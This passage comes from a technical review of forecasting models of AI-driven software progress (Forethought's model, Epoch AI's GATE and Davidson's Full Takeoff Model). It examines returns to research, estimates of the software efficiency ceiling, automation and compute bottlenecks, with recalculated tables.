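| 66 | 75% | 0.30 | 40 years | about 80 years |

Progress stops accelerating after one-sixth of the distance, when r falls to 1. At that point software is improving only a third faster than at the start. In general, acceleration ends after 1 − 1/r of the distance, where r is the starting value. If r starts at 2, for example, acceleration ends halfway. This share does not depend on p or the position of the ceiling, although a more distant ceiling allows more progress before acceleration ends.

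Progress then slows sharply. Halfway to the ceiling, r is 0.6 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Once r is 0.3, each doubling takes more than 60% longer. Ten years after full automation, software has covered about two-thirds of the distance, and the remaining third is practically out of reach. Software would therefore improve by less than the median ceiling of 11 OOMs.

*GATE*'s factor would have a much milder effect on the same scenario. If r stayed at 1.2 and the growth rate shrank in proportion to the remaining distance, progress would accelerate until two-thirds of the way to the ceiling and peak at about 2.5 times its starting speed, compared with 1.3 times under Forethought's rule. *GATE*'s low effective returns come from combining this factor with a small λ and a ceiling only four OOMs away.

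### What the simulations found

Forethought used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from chosen ranges.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Starting r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Forethought drew the distance uniformly and the other three inputs uniformly on a log scale. It drew p and r independently, so a high p usually comes with a high β. Forethought defends this choice on the grounds that historical data are mainly evidence about r, the ratio between p and β.

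The results compare software progress after full automation with the recent pace of all AI progress, including progress from more computing power. Three years of AI progress in one year therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. The table's last column is a separate calculation from the same inputs. It shows the results if software kept improving at its initial faster speed until it reached the ceiling.

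| Progress | Time taken | Forethought's result | With a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year or less | 18% | 10% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

The headline result, a chance of about 60% that three years of progress will happen in one, depends mostly on the assumed initial speed-up and very little on the returns to research. Any initial speed-up of six or more is enough if the pace then stays the same. Forethought based its assumed speed-up on surveys of AI researchers, a simple economic model and other rough estimates. Returns above 1 matter much more for the extreme outcomes, because with these inputs ten years of progress in four months would be impossible without acceleration.

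The ceiling also limits the extreme outcomes. In 40% of the runs, software starts less than ten years' worth of progress from the ceiling, so they cannot produce that much progress however high r is. Forethought concludes that progress will not be 30 times faster over a full year unless AI research changes radically. In these simulations that is true by construction, because the most distant ceiling is 16 years' worth of progress away.

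### Retraining and a gradual start

Forethought tested two changes to the model. The first accounts for the time companies need to train each new generation of AI. If software progress becomes twice as fast, training must too, or it will slow progress down. Companies can speed up training by using one doubling of software efficiency to shorten training runs, which leaves less for improving the AI. If the pace of progress would have doubled after five doublings of software efficiency without this change, it doubles after six with it.

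To represent this, Forethought replaces the exponent x in the third step of the algorithm with x / (1 + |x|). Its explanation mixes up the signs for accelerating and slowing progress, but the final formula works for both. The change makes little difference to the results. The chance of three years' progress in one year goes from 56% to 57%, and the chance of ten years' progress from 17% to 19%. (The baseline figures differ by a point from those in the main results, presumably because of random variation between sets of runs.)

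Adding this obstacle doesn't lower the probability of very fast progress, because the formula reduces slowdowns as well as acceleration. Companies can do longer training runs when progress is slow. The formula has the greatest effect on large exponents, which mostly occur when r is already well below 1. When r is 1.2, the exponent only changes from −0.050 to −0.048, but when r is 0.3, it drops from 0.70 to 0.41.

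The second variant starts with present-day AI and lets the speed-up build over five years, from 10% to its full value. Because this version simulates the progress made before full automation, Forethought removes its earlier deduction for that progress. The median r rises from 1.2 to 1.7, and the ceiling moves three orders of magnitude further away. The chance that one year brings three years' progress is 59%, about the same as before, but the chance that it brings ten years' progress rises from 17% to 32%.

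Forethought attributes the increase to the higher inputs, which leave r at about 1.3 when 11 OOMs remain, instead of the main version's 1.2. Davidson has acknowledged that a gradual start with unchanged inputs would make the explosion less dramatic, because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements. The 32% is therefore better evidence of how sensitive the forecast is to r than of how a gradual start affects it.

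### Does r fall in a straight line?

Forethought has little evidence for its assumption that r falls by the same amount with each doubling. It accepts that returns could collapse far from the ceiling, perhaps because large improvements require experiments too big for companies' existing chips. Returns could also stay near their current level until software is within one OOM of the ceiling.

The next table shows the median case, with 88 doublings to the ceiling, under each of these alternatives. The early collapse is an arbitrary example in which r drops to 0.4, the bottom of Forethought's starting range, after ten doublings. The table's figures are new calculations made with the published algorithm.

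| How returns change | Peak speed, relative to the start | Most AI progress in any one year |
|---|---|---|
| r drops to 0.4 after ten doublings and stays there | 1.4 times | 2.3 years |
| r falls steadily to zero (Forethought's rule) | 1.3 times | 4.4 years |
| r stays at 1.2, with *GATE*'s limiting factor | 2.5 times | about 8 years |
| r stays at 1.2 until the last OOM, then falls steadily to zero | 17 times | 11 years |

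All four rows have the same ceiling, starting r and initial speed-up. In the last row, software reaches the ceiling in under 11 months. The shape of the decline therefore matters about as much as the inputs that Forethought varied. Forethought's simulations use only one shape, so the published probabilities leave out this uncertainty.

Golub's review raises the same issue for *GATE*. He asks how the conclusions would change if the growth curves were "logistic curves masquerading as exponential". A logistic curve is S-shaped, with growth that looks exponential for a long time and then levels off. *GATE* already has a different S-shaped curve for software. With constant spending and φ at zero, its limiting factor produces a Gompertz curve, in which the growth rate starts to fall immediately.

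A logistic curve with the same ceiling would slow down much later. Its growth rate is proportional to 1 − S/Smax, so when software reaches 100 times its starting efficiency, the ceiling has slowed growth by only 1%, compared with 50% in *GATE*. Effective returns would start at 1.25 and would not fall to 0.63 until software was one OOM from the ceiling. Golub's change would therefore make software progress faster, unless the ceiling were also much closer than four OOMs.

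There are reasonable arguments for an early decline in returns. In *RSI Simulator*, a model of self-improving AI by the investment firm Paradigm, acceleration can sustain itself for a time and then stop long before AI reaches any physical limit. Paradigm considers this likely if computing power remains a bottleneck. Forethought also cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett as doubting that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude, whereas its own model usually produces several.

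Training data may be another reason. Much recent progress came from training larger systems on text that people had already put on the internet. AI researchers can't find another supply of that size, so they would have to produce new data themselves. Davidson accepts that this is one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He also points out that internet text is poorly suited to teaching AI to carry out real tasks, so data made for that purpose might be much more useful.

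The case for a late decline is weaker, because the main evidence for it is that no slowdown is visible so far, and a gradual decline would be hard to see in past data. If r falls in a straight line to zero over 14 orders of magnitude of progress, the first two lower it by only a seventh, which is much less than the uncertainty in any available estimate. A modeller should at least run versions with an early and a late decline alongside the straight line and report all three.

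### Objections to Forethought's forecast

Some readers objected that a long paper with equations and thousands of simulated futures makes the forecast look far more rigorous than its evidence justifies, and could lead people to trust numbers that are partly guesses, especially the distance to the ceiling. Davidson replied that the model is only four lines long and that most of the paper explains how he chose the inputs. He argued that writing the model down lets others see what the assumptions imply and replace the ones they reject. He agreed that his range for the ceiling was too narrow.

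Davidson's defence works well for the algorithm, which is simple enough to check by hand, but less well for the probabilities, which also depend on how wide Forethought chose to make each input range. The paper does warn readers not to trust the exact numbers.

Another objection is that Forethought counts better AI as extra copies, but a much more intelligent researcher might have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers could produce. Davidson agrees this is possible. His method starts from the benefit of a small increase in ability and assumes that every later increase of the same size helps by the same proportion. The model also assumes that adding copies never stops helping. He considers both assumptions unrealistic if taken literally, but hopes their errors roughly cancel.

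The algorithm still applies this conversion when software has doubled 44 times, halfway to the median ceiling, which is equivalent to multiplying the number of AI researchers by about 18 trillion. Data on human researchers can't show whether p stays at 0.3 over such a range. If the benefit of greater ability shrinks sooner than it did for the small increases Davidson started from, p will fall along with r. If greater ability makes new lines of research possible, r could rise for a time before any ceiling starts to matter, which the algorithm can't represent.

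## Deciding how far away the ceiling is

*GATE* puts the ceiling 4 OOMs above the software of early 2025. Forethought puts it 6 to 16 OOMs above the software of the first AI that can fully automate AI research, which would itself be well ahead of 2025 software. We can't work out the distance from physics and computer science. *GATE* lists known limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but these show only that a ceiling exists, not how little computing an AI needs to learn.

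### Three arguments behind GATE's figure

Epoch AI calls this parameter highly speculative and supports its default with three rough arguments. One starts from the minimum computing needed to train an image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories. Bubeck and Sellke (2022) proved that a model needs at least n × d parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to fit n data points smoothly, where d is the number of dimensions in which the data vary. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, Epoch AI sets n at 1,000, the number of categories, and d at about 40, which gives 40,000 parameters.

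A typical picture of 500 by 500 pixels contains about 4,000 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, and Epoch AI supposes that better algorithms could manage with a tenth as many. One picture per category then makes 400,000 patches. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each patch:

6 × 40,000 × 400,000 ≈ 10¹¹ FLOP

ViT-Huge/14, the image model that Epoch AI uses for comparison, took 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, so the gap is a little over 10 orders of magnitude.

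The calculation sets n to 1,000, but in the theorem n is the number of training examples, and ImageNet's main training set has about 1.3 million pictures. Because n enters the calculation twice, using 1.3 million raises the minimum to about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and shrinks the gap to 4.4 OOMs. Perhaps a system could learn each category from a single picture, but the calculation assumes this without evidence. Since changing this one input shrinks the gap by six OOMs, the argument is weak evidence even for image classifiers, and weaker still for AI that does research.

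Epoch AI takes another argument from Davidson's compute-centric framework. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson's median estimate is that training AGI with the algorithms of 2020 would take 10³⁶ FLOP. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person grows up and learns a profession on about 10²⁴. The difference is 12 OOMs. (Davidson's "effective FLOP gap" of 4 OOMs is a separate quantity. It is the extra training needed to get from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, and it implies nothing about a ceiling.)

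This comparison is much better than the one with image classifiers, because people can learn a profession with roughly that much computing. But a newborn's brain is already the product of evolution, and nobody knows how much computing AI developers would need to make up for that head start. The starting figure is also very uncertain. Epoch AI considers anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP plausible for full automation, which would put the brain 9 to 17 OOMs away.

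The last argument extrapolates from the past. Algorithms for language and vision have improved by about 0.4 OOMs a year, or roughly 4 OOMs since 2014, and Epoch AI thinks it more likely than not that they will improve by another 4. This resembles the rule of thumb that, if we know only how far a process has come, there are even odds that it will go at least as far again. The rule supports a median of 4 more OOMs, but with a very wide spread. It gives only a two-thirds chance of at least 2 more, which Epoch AI uses as its lower bound, and a one-in-four chance of 12 or more.

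The estimate of 4 OOMs of past progress may also be too high. OpenAI's slower estimate, which excludes the benefits of scale, is that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI chose that pace for the start of its simulation because it expects progress towards automating all tasks to be slower than progress on narrow tests. At that pace, efficiency has improved by about 2.5 OOMs since 2014, and the rule of thumb would also give a median of 2.5 OOMs.

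Only extrapolation supports the default of 4 OOMs, as the other two arguments give 10 and 12. Combined with the rest of *GATE*, the default also implies that the best possible software is far worse at learning than a person. That could be true, but a modeller who accepts the default is also assuming this. Full automation in *GATE* takes 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP of training, which extra computing at run time can reduce by 2.5 OOMs. Even with that reduction and with software at its ceiling, 4 OOMs better than in 2025, the training would take 10³⁰ physical FLOP, a million times what a human brain uses in 30 years.

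The published ranges differ too. The documentation gives 2 to 12 OOMs, while the technical paper for *GATE* gives a maximum efficiency between 50 and 10⁸, or about 1.7 to 8 OOMs. That range excludes the results of two of the paper's three arguments. The paper's default is 10⁴ in the table but 10⁵ in the heading of the explanation.

### From automated researchers to the human brain, and beyond

Forethought uses the same figure for the brain but a different starting point. It supposes that a company trains its first fully automated AI researcher with 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI expects the biggest AI company to be able to use by the end of the decade. It also supposes that this system does as much research per operation as a human expert's brain. A company that could perform 10²¹ operations a second would then have the equivalent of a million researchers. If it had started with about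 1,000 people, that would be close to the 900-fold increase in research labour by which Forethought defines full automation.

A human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, so the AI's training is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) less efficient than the human's. Forethought gives a range of 2 to 6 OOMs because both figures are uncertain.

The distance to the ceiling therefore depends on how much compute it takes to train the first automated researcher. If training takes 10³⁰ FLOP, software has 6 OOMs to gain before it matches the brain, but if it takes 10²⁶, there are only 2. If very good software makes full automation possible with less compute, software has less room to improve afterwards. Forethought's simulations leave this connection out because they sample the distance independently of when or how full automation happens.

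The ceiling could be higher than the human brain's learning efficiency. Forethought lists seven ways in which software might learn more efficiently than people do, and guesses how large the gain from each would be.

| Possible improvement | Gain | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 times | A lifetime is too short to train a brain fully |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 times | Even a dedicated expert spends most hours on other things |
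| Better data | 3 to 300 times | AI could prepare excellent lessons and demonstrate superhuman work |
| Fewer physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | Brain signals are slow, and each synapse can learn only from its surroundings |
| The best of human variation | 3 to 10 times | Combining favourable mutations might add 100 IQ points |
| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 times | Evolution searches blindly and had to fit the brain's design into the genome |
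| Coordination | 3 to 10 times | Copies of an AI could share internal states instead of talking |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,000, or 4 OOMs, and multiplying the high ones gives 14 OOMs. Forethought considered 14 OOMs extremely high and suspected that it had counted some gains twice, so it lowered the upper figure to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to match the brain gives a final range of 6 to 16 OOMs.

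The worry about double counting is justified because some of the gains overlap. A learner with better data needs less of it, so the gains from more data and from better data can't simply be multiplied. A learning rule that can pass information across a whole network could be counted twice, once as an escape from the brain's physical constraints and once as a better learning rule. Coordination is a different kind of gain, because it makes a team of AIs more productive without making any of them cheaper to train.

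Present AI already has several of these advantages. Neural networks reuse the same parameters in different places, which brains can't do, and they learn by a rule that adjusts the whole network at once. They also train on far more text than anyone could read. Forethought estimates that the first automated researcher will have these advantages and still learn 4 OOMs less efficiently than a person. To reach the ceiling, software would have to keep them and also gain whatever makes the brain so efficient, and the two may not be compatible.

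The largest factor, more data, has the weakest basis. The brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses and takes in about 10⁹ data points in 30 years, if we count one a second. Under the Chinchilla rule for language models, a model should get about 20 data points per parameter, so by that standard the brain gets about two million times too little data for its size. Forethought calculates that a model trained in the recommended proportions could match the brain with 4 to 5 OOMs less compute.

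The formula behind the rule also puts that model at roughly 300 million parameters and 7 billion data points. That is smaller than GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, which could barely write a coherent story. The result suggests that synapses and seconds of experience are poor stand-ins for parameters and words. Forethought accepts that the brain may follow a completely different rule, so its low figure for this factor is only 10. Without this factor, the other six multiply to between 3 and 9 OOMs.

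Adding all the low ends and all the high ends gives a range whose extremes are very unlikely if the seven factors and the gap between AI and the brain vary independently. If each is also equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a log scale, the total would usually lie between 10 and 16 OOMs, with a median of 13. A total near 6 would be almost impossible, since every item would have to be near its minimum. The lower half of Forethought's range therefore makes sense mainly as an allowance for the list itself being wrong.

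There is little historical evidence for gains of this size. Forethought cites an Epoch AI finding that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and is not aware of a much larger gain over any period.

### Putting the distances on the same scale

| Estimate | Counted from | Distance in OOMs | Distance from the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, Epoch AI | A 2021 image model | 10 | about 9 |
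| Brain comparison, Davidson | 2020 algorithms | 12 | about 10 |
| Past progress, Epoch AI | 2025 | 4 | 4 |
| Matching the brain, Forethought | Full automation | 2 to 6 | 5 to 9 |
| Final range, Forethought | Full automation | 6 to 16 | 9 to 19 |

The last column subtracts 0.4 OOMs for each year before 2025 and adds the 3 OOMs that Forethought expects by 2030. On this common scale, the two models' central estimates are 4 and 14, which are further apart than the original 4 and 11. A simulation that starts at the end of 2026 should subtract another 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs from every figure in that column, to account for nearly two more years of progress at the rates Epoch AI uses.

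Both brain comparisons end at 10²⁴ FLOP and differ only in where they begin. Training Forethought's automated researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOP with the software of its own time. With 2020 algorithms it would take about 10³³, a thousandth of Davidson's median for AGI. Part of the difference is reasonable, since Davidson's AGI has to do nearly all cognitive tasks, not just AI research. But the two comparisons aren't independent evidence for a distant ceiling, because an error in the brain estimate would affect both.

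The definition of the ceiling also differs between models. *GATE* defines it as the most efficient software possible within deep learning, the present approach to AI. Forethought also counts improvements from outside that approach, such as writing knowledge directly into a program, so its ceiling should be higher even on the same evidence.

The distance to the ceiling also depends on which kind of improvement is being measured. The classifier and brain arguments concern how far developers could reduce the computing needed for a fixed ability. Forethought's range concerns how much more capable AI could become with the same computing, and Forethought thinks the scope for reductions could be much smaller. Reducing 10²⁸ FLOP by sixteen OOMs would leave 10¹² FLOP, which is what a brain does in a thousandth of a second and too little to train a researcher. Abstract measures such as effective compute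 treat the two kinds of improvement as equivalent, so a modeller can use evidence about one to set a limit on the other without anyone noticing.

### How much the choice matters

Forethought plots runs with the ceiling at 7, 10.5 and 14 years' worth of AI progress. It treats one OOM as one year because the effective compute used for training has recently grown about tenfold a year. A more distant ceiling lets software accelerate for longer and level off higher. The table shows these cases recalculated with the published algorithm, plus one where the ceiling is 4 years away, which is roughly where software would match the brain. The initial speed-up is 8 and p is 0.3 in every case. Peak speeds are relative to the pace just after full automation.

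| Distance to the ceiling | Peak speed, r = 1.2 | Most progress in one year, r = 1.2 | Peak speed, r = 2 | Most progress in one year, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.1 times | 2.8 years | 3 times | 3.9 years |
| 7 years | 1.2 times | 3.6 years | 6 times | 6.3 years |
| 10.5 years | 1.3 times | 4.4 years | 15 times | 9.1 years |
| 14 years | 1.4 times | 4.9 years | 38 times | 12.0 years |

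With Forethought's median r of 1.2, the position of the ceiling has little effect. Doubling the distance from 7 years to 14 adds only about a third to the progress made in the fastest year, because r soon falls below 1 wherever the ceiling is. With r at 2, the same change makes the peak six times faster, and software gets most of the way to the ceiling within a year. An error in the distance therefore matters most in the runs that produce an extreme explosion. A modeller could improve the median forecast more by refining the estimate of r.

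The table counts each year of progress as eight doublings of software. Forethought gives four in a footnote, but at four, even the most distant ceiling would be within eight years' worth of progress, and some of Forethought's runs produce ten years' worth or more in a single year. Converting directly from OOMs puts the median ceiling 73 doublings away instead of 88, because eleven OOMs are about 37 doublings of training efficiency and each of those counts as two doublings of software.

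If *GATE*'s default total of 4 OOMs is right, there may be hardly any explosion to simulate. Subtracting Forethought's 3 OOMs of progress before full automation leaves 1. At *GATE*'s slower initial pace, software would gain only about 1 OOM by 2030, leaving 3. Either way, software alone could supply at most about one to three years' worth of progress after that date, however high r was. That fits Erdil and Barnett's doubts about a long explosion, though things other than a nearby ceiling could also stop one early.

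## Adding automation and scarce computing power: the compute-centric framework

Scarce computing power could end a software explosion early even if the ceiling is far away, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Davidson's compute-centric framework accounts for this, and for the years in which AI can do only some research tasks. Its simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, estimates the time between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them.

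The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents three production functions as the core of the model, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each function calculates output from capital, human labour, effective compute and a level of automation. The simulation then uses that output to calculate the capital, compute and automation available at the next step.

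### From training compute to automated tasks

The level of automation depends on the largest training run so far:

effective training compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run of 10³² effective FLOP (measured in FLOP with 2020 algorithms), and all of them after 10³⁶. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task only if organisations could profitably hand it over with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. The model fills in the levels of automation between 20% and 100% with a method that Davidson calls "pretty hacky" in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of his study.

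AI needs slightly less training to automate research tasks than other work. By the time it can automate 20% of tasks across the economy, it may already have automated 40% of those in AI research.

Automating a task also takes enough computing power to run the AI in place of everyone who now does it. Davidson's central estimate is that an AI able to do every task needs 10¹⁷ operations a second to match one person, while AI for the easiest fifth of tasks needs 10¹⁵. This requirement rarely delays the automation of AI software work, because so few people do that work.

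Human investment also grows faster once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, which Davidson calls "wake up". Human labour in software research then grows by 25% a year instead of 20%, and spending on hardware research by 17% instead of about 4%. The share of the world's chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a limit. Davidson based these rates on cases such as wartime munitions production and the growth of chip companies. Investment follows these preset rates, whereas in *GATE* a planner decides how much to invest.

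### How the tasks combine

The simplest version of the model combines human and AI research like this:

E = L^(1 − f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of tasks AI has automated. The growth rate of research input is a weighted average of the growth rates of L and C, with a weight of 1 − f on L and f on C. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, AI adds 25 percentage points to the growth of research input once it has automated a quarter of the tasks. That equals the growth Davidson expects from human investment after "wake up".

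This version makes it too easy to compensate for the tasks AI can't do. The full model uses a constant-elasticity function instead, which for equally important tasks we can write as:

E = [(1 − f) × h^ρ + f × a^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here h is the output on each task that people do, and a is the output on each task that AI does. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how well more output on one task can make up for less on another. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0 the elasticity is 1 and the formula reduces to the simpler version. Davidson's best guess is ρ = −0.5, which gives an elasticity of two-thirds.

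Suppose AI automates half the tasks. People move to the other half, so they do twice as much of each remaining task. If AI only keeps pace with them, total output doubles. If AI does an unlimited amount of its own tasks, the term a^ρ shrinks to zero, because ρ is negative, and only the human term is left:

(0.5 × 2^(−0.5))^(−2) = 8

So automating half the tasks multiplies output by 2 to 8, depending on how much computing power companies devote to AI workers. Automating a fraction f of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − f) and at most 1/(1 − f)^(1 − 1/ρ), which is the cube of the minimum when ρ = −0.5.

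| Share of tasks automated | Minimum increase in output | Maximum increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Most of the gain comes late in automation, with the step from 75% to 90% raising the maximum about 16-fold, while the first 20% only doubles it. The economists Jones and Tonetti describe the same property in their model of automation, in which the "weakest links" constrain production. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would only equal the output of that one task.

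Davidson expects research to be near the top of these ranges. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he assumes that after "wake up", companies quickly devote up to a fifth of the world's computing power to AI systems that work on software. But the table shows only the immediate effect on research input, and the boost to progress fades as the easy improvements run out.

### Equipment, experiments and the law of motion

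AI can't replace laboratories or chip factories, so the model reserves a fixed share of hardware research for physical equipment. In the simpler version of the formula, that gives:

E = K^α × [L^(1 − f) × C^f]^(1 − α)

K is equipment, and α (alpha) is its share, which Davidson sets at 0.3. Software research has the same structure, but computing power for experiments takes the place of equipment. Davidson counts it in physical FLOP, not effective FLOP. Better algorithms therefore let the same chips run more AI researchers, but they don't let those researchers run more experiments. (A footnote in the long report says that the simulation leaves out the experiment bottleneck, so anyone using a published result should check which version produced it.)

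The model then raises each year's research output to a power below 1 before adding it to the cumulative total, as *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* explains. If Q is that total and k is a constant, we can write:

yearly increase in Q = E^λ

S = constant × Q^k

Differentiating the second equation gives the standard law of motion for software, with β = 1/k and r = λ × k. Past data on spending and efficiency determine only the product λ × k, so Davidson's 1.25 can be compared with the other models' values of r, apart from the difference in units.

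These equations also show how much automation is needed for software progress to accelerate on its own. If the number of chips, the number of human researchers and the share of tasks automated all stay constant, each doubling of software raises research input by a factor of 2^((1 − α) × f), so progress accelerates only if r × (1 − α) × f is above 1. With r at 1.25 and experiments ignored (α = 0), AI would have to do more than 80% of the research tasks. If experiments had a share of 20% (α = 0.2), even full automation would only keep growth constant. In the simulation, progress speeds up well before automation reaches these levels, because f keeps rising and people keep adding chips and researchers.

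### Returns near the ceilings

The returns of 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware are only starting values. The Full Takeoff Model puts a ceiling on both software and FLOP per dollar, and it lowers the returns to research on each as its ceiling gets closer. For hardware, the *Takeoff speeds report* describes r as falling towards 0 at the physical limit. Forethought's model also lowers returns as technology approaches a ceiling, but *GATE* does not.

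The shape of this decline can matter as much as the position of the ceiling, so a modeller who wants to reproduce Davidson's results should take the formula from the code and not assume a straight line. The code is public, but Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* repository is labelled as unfinished and in need of cleanup.

Hardware data provide some evidence that returns fall over time. Davidson found that each doubling of cumulative research spending produced about 7.1 doublings of FLOP per dollar between 1970 and 2008, but only 4.3 between 2008 and 2018. For graphics processors alone, the figure from 2006 to 2022 was 5.2, which he took as his median. The drop could mean that chips are approaching a limit or that progress slowed temporarily, and ten years of data on one technology aren't enough to tell which. Davidson's estimate for software comes from a single period, so it doesn't show whether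 r was already falling.

The ceilings probably affect Davidson's headline forecast less than Forethought's, because his measure of takeoff ends when AI can automate every task, which is where Forethought's simulation begins. For the period after that point, his report gives about a 65% chance that AI will temporarily improve software faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

### What the model forecast in 2023

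Davidson built up his forecast in stages, which makes it possible to see how much automation contributes.

| Version | Years from 20% to 100% automation |
|---|---|
| Simple sum of growth rates, without automation | 8 |
| Full simulation, without automation | 12 |
| Full simulation, with automation | 5 |
| Median of the random simulations | 3 |

The first version divides the distance, four orders of magnitude, by the growth rate of effective training compute, about half an order of magnitude a year. Takeoff is slower in the full simulation because it models human investment in more detail, including several further delays.

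In the simulation, automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. Davidson noticed that a much simpler model gives the same answer. Suppose the speed of AI progress is inversely proportional to the distance left, so it has doubled by the halfway point. Without automation, the last 80% of the distance takes 0.8 units of time. With automation, it takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times less. The agreement suggests that the speed-up doesn't come from some obscure detail of the simulation, though it doesn't show that the forecast is right.

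Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes its website, where readers can change the model's inputs and see the results of 10,000 random simulations. In Davidson's published results, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years, and another tenth took more than 12.5. The median is shorter than the best-guess case partly because the simulations discard combinations of inputs that imply AI had already automated more of the economy than it really had. Discarding them lowers the median distance from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The simulations also allow for research being much easier to automate than other work.

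The median year for full automation was 2043. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports slightly different medians, with full automation in 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years. When Davidson reran the simulations with a median training requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the median year for full automation fell to 2033 and the median takeoff shrank to 1.7 years. All these forecasts started from the training runs of 2022, the largest of which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

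The simulated acceleration comes mostly in the last two years:

| Years before full automation | Time for software to double | Time for FLOP per dollar to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |

Software progress becomes more than ten times faster over those nine years purely because research input grows, since the model never raises r.

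Davidson's personal forecast had the same 3-year median as the simulated one but a wider range, with a tenth percentile of 0.3 years and a ninetieth of 20. He gave more weight to very fast takeoffs because AI's abilities might jump, and more to slow ones because the model leaves out delays in collecting data, moving workers to new jobs and putting AI to use.

To find out which inputs matter most, Davidson and Epoch AI moved each from its cautious value to its aggressive value while keeping the others fixed. Davidson ranked them like this:

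1. The training needed for AI that can do all cognitive tasks
2. The distance from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel
4. The returns to software research
5. How much easier research is to automate than other work
6. How strongly unautomated tasks hold back research
7. How far extra computing at run time can replace training

The first two inputs set how far AI has to go, and most of the others affect how fast it gets there. Software returns ranked fourth, although Davidson varied them widely, from 0.8 to 5. But the test changes only one input at a time, so it can understate the importance of inputs whose effects depend on each other. For example, whether software returns are 1.25 or 5 matters much less if unautomated tasks or scarce experiments keep AI from adding much to research.

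### Returns can fall without a ceiling

Once AI has automated every cognitive task, computing power for experiments is the only scarce input left in software research. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) describes this problem informally. A large AI workforce can choose and design better experiments, but once it is making the best use of its chips, progress will slow unless it gets more of them.

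The formal version, which Forethought credits to a post by Epoch AI, uses the standard two-input formula from economics:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For software research, Y is research output, K is computing power for experiments and L is cognitive labour. If ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, and adding labour alone can't raise output above a fixed limit. If both inputs start at 1, that limit is α^(1/ρ) times the starting output.

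The return to labour falls long before output reaches the limit. A 1% increase in labour raises output by a percentage equal to labour's share:

labour's share = (1 − α)L^ρ / [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]

When ρ is 0, labour's share stays at 1 − α. When ρ is negative, the share shrinks towards zero as labour grows and computing power doesn't. The effective value of r is λ × labour's share / β, so it falls too, even if λ and β never change and software has no ceiling.

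Forethought's main model avoids this decline by assuming an elasticity of 1, with labour's share fixed at one half. The table shows how much depends on that elasticity by comparing it with two lower values. Davidson used the first, two-thirds, for cognitive tasks in 2023. The second, 0.8, is close to the value implied by his guess that unlimited AI labour would speed up hardware research about 100 times if equipment had a 30% share. The table's results are new calculations that use Forethought's own figures: full automation is equivalent to 900 times as much research labour, λ is 0.6, and r is 1.2 when labour's share is one half. They also assume that labour and computing power had equal shares before automation.

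| Elasticity | Speed-up from 900 times the labour | From 9,000 times | From unlimited labour | r at 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Forethought) | 7.7 times | 15 times | No limit | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 times | 4.2 times | 5.3 times | 0.37 |
| 0.67 | 2.2 times | 2.3 times | 2.3 times | 0.08 |

With an elasticity of 1, the result is close to the eightfold initial speed-up in Forethought's median case. At 0.8, the speed-up is less than half as large, and software progress starts to slow immediately because r is already far below 1. At two-thirds, a further tenfold increase in AI researchers makes almost no difference. A modeller who lowers the elasticity needs to lower both the initial speed-up and r, because the same shortage of computing power affects both.

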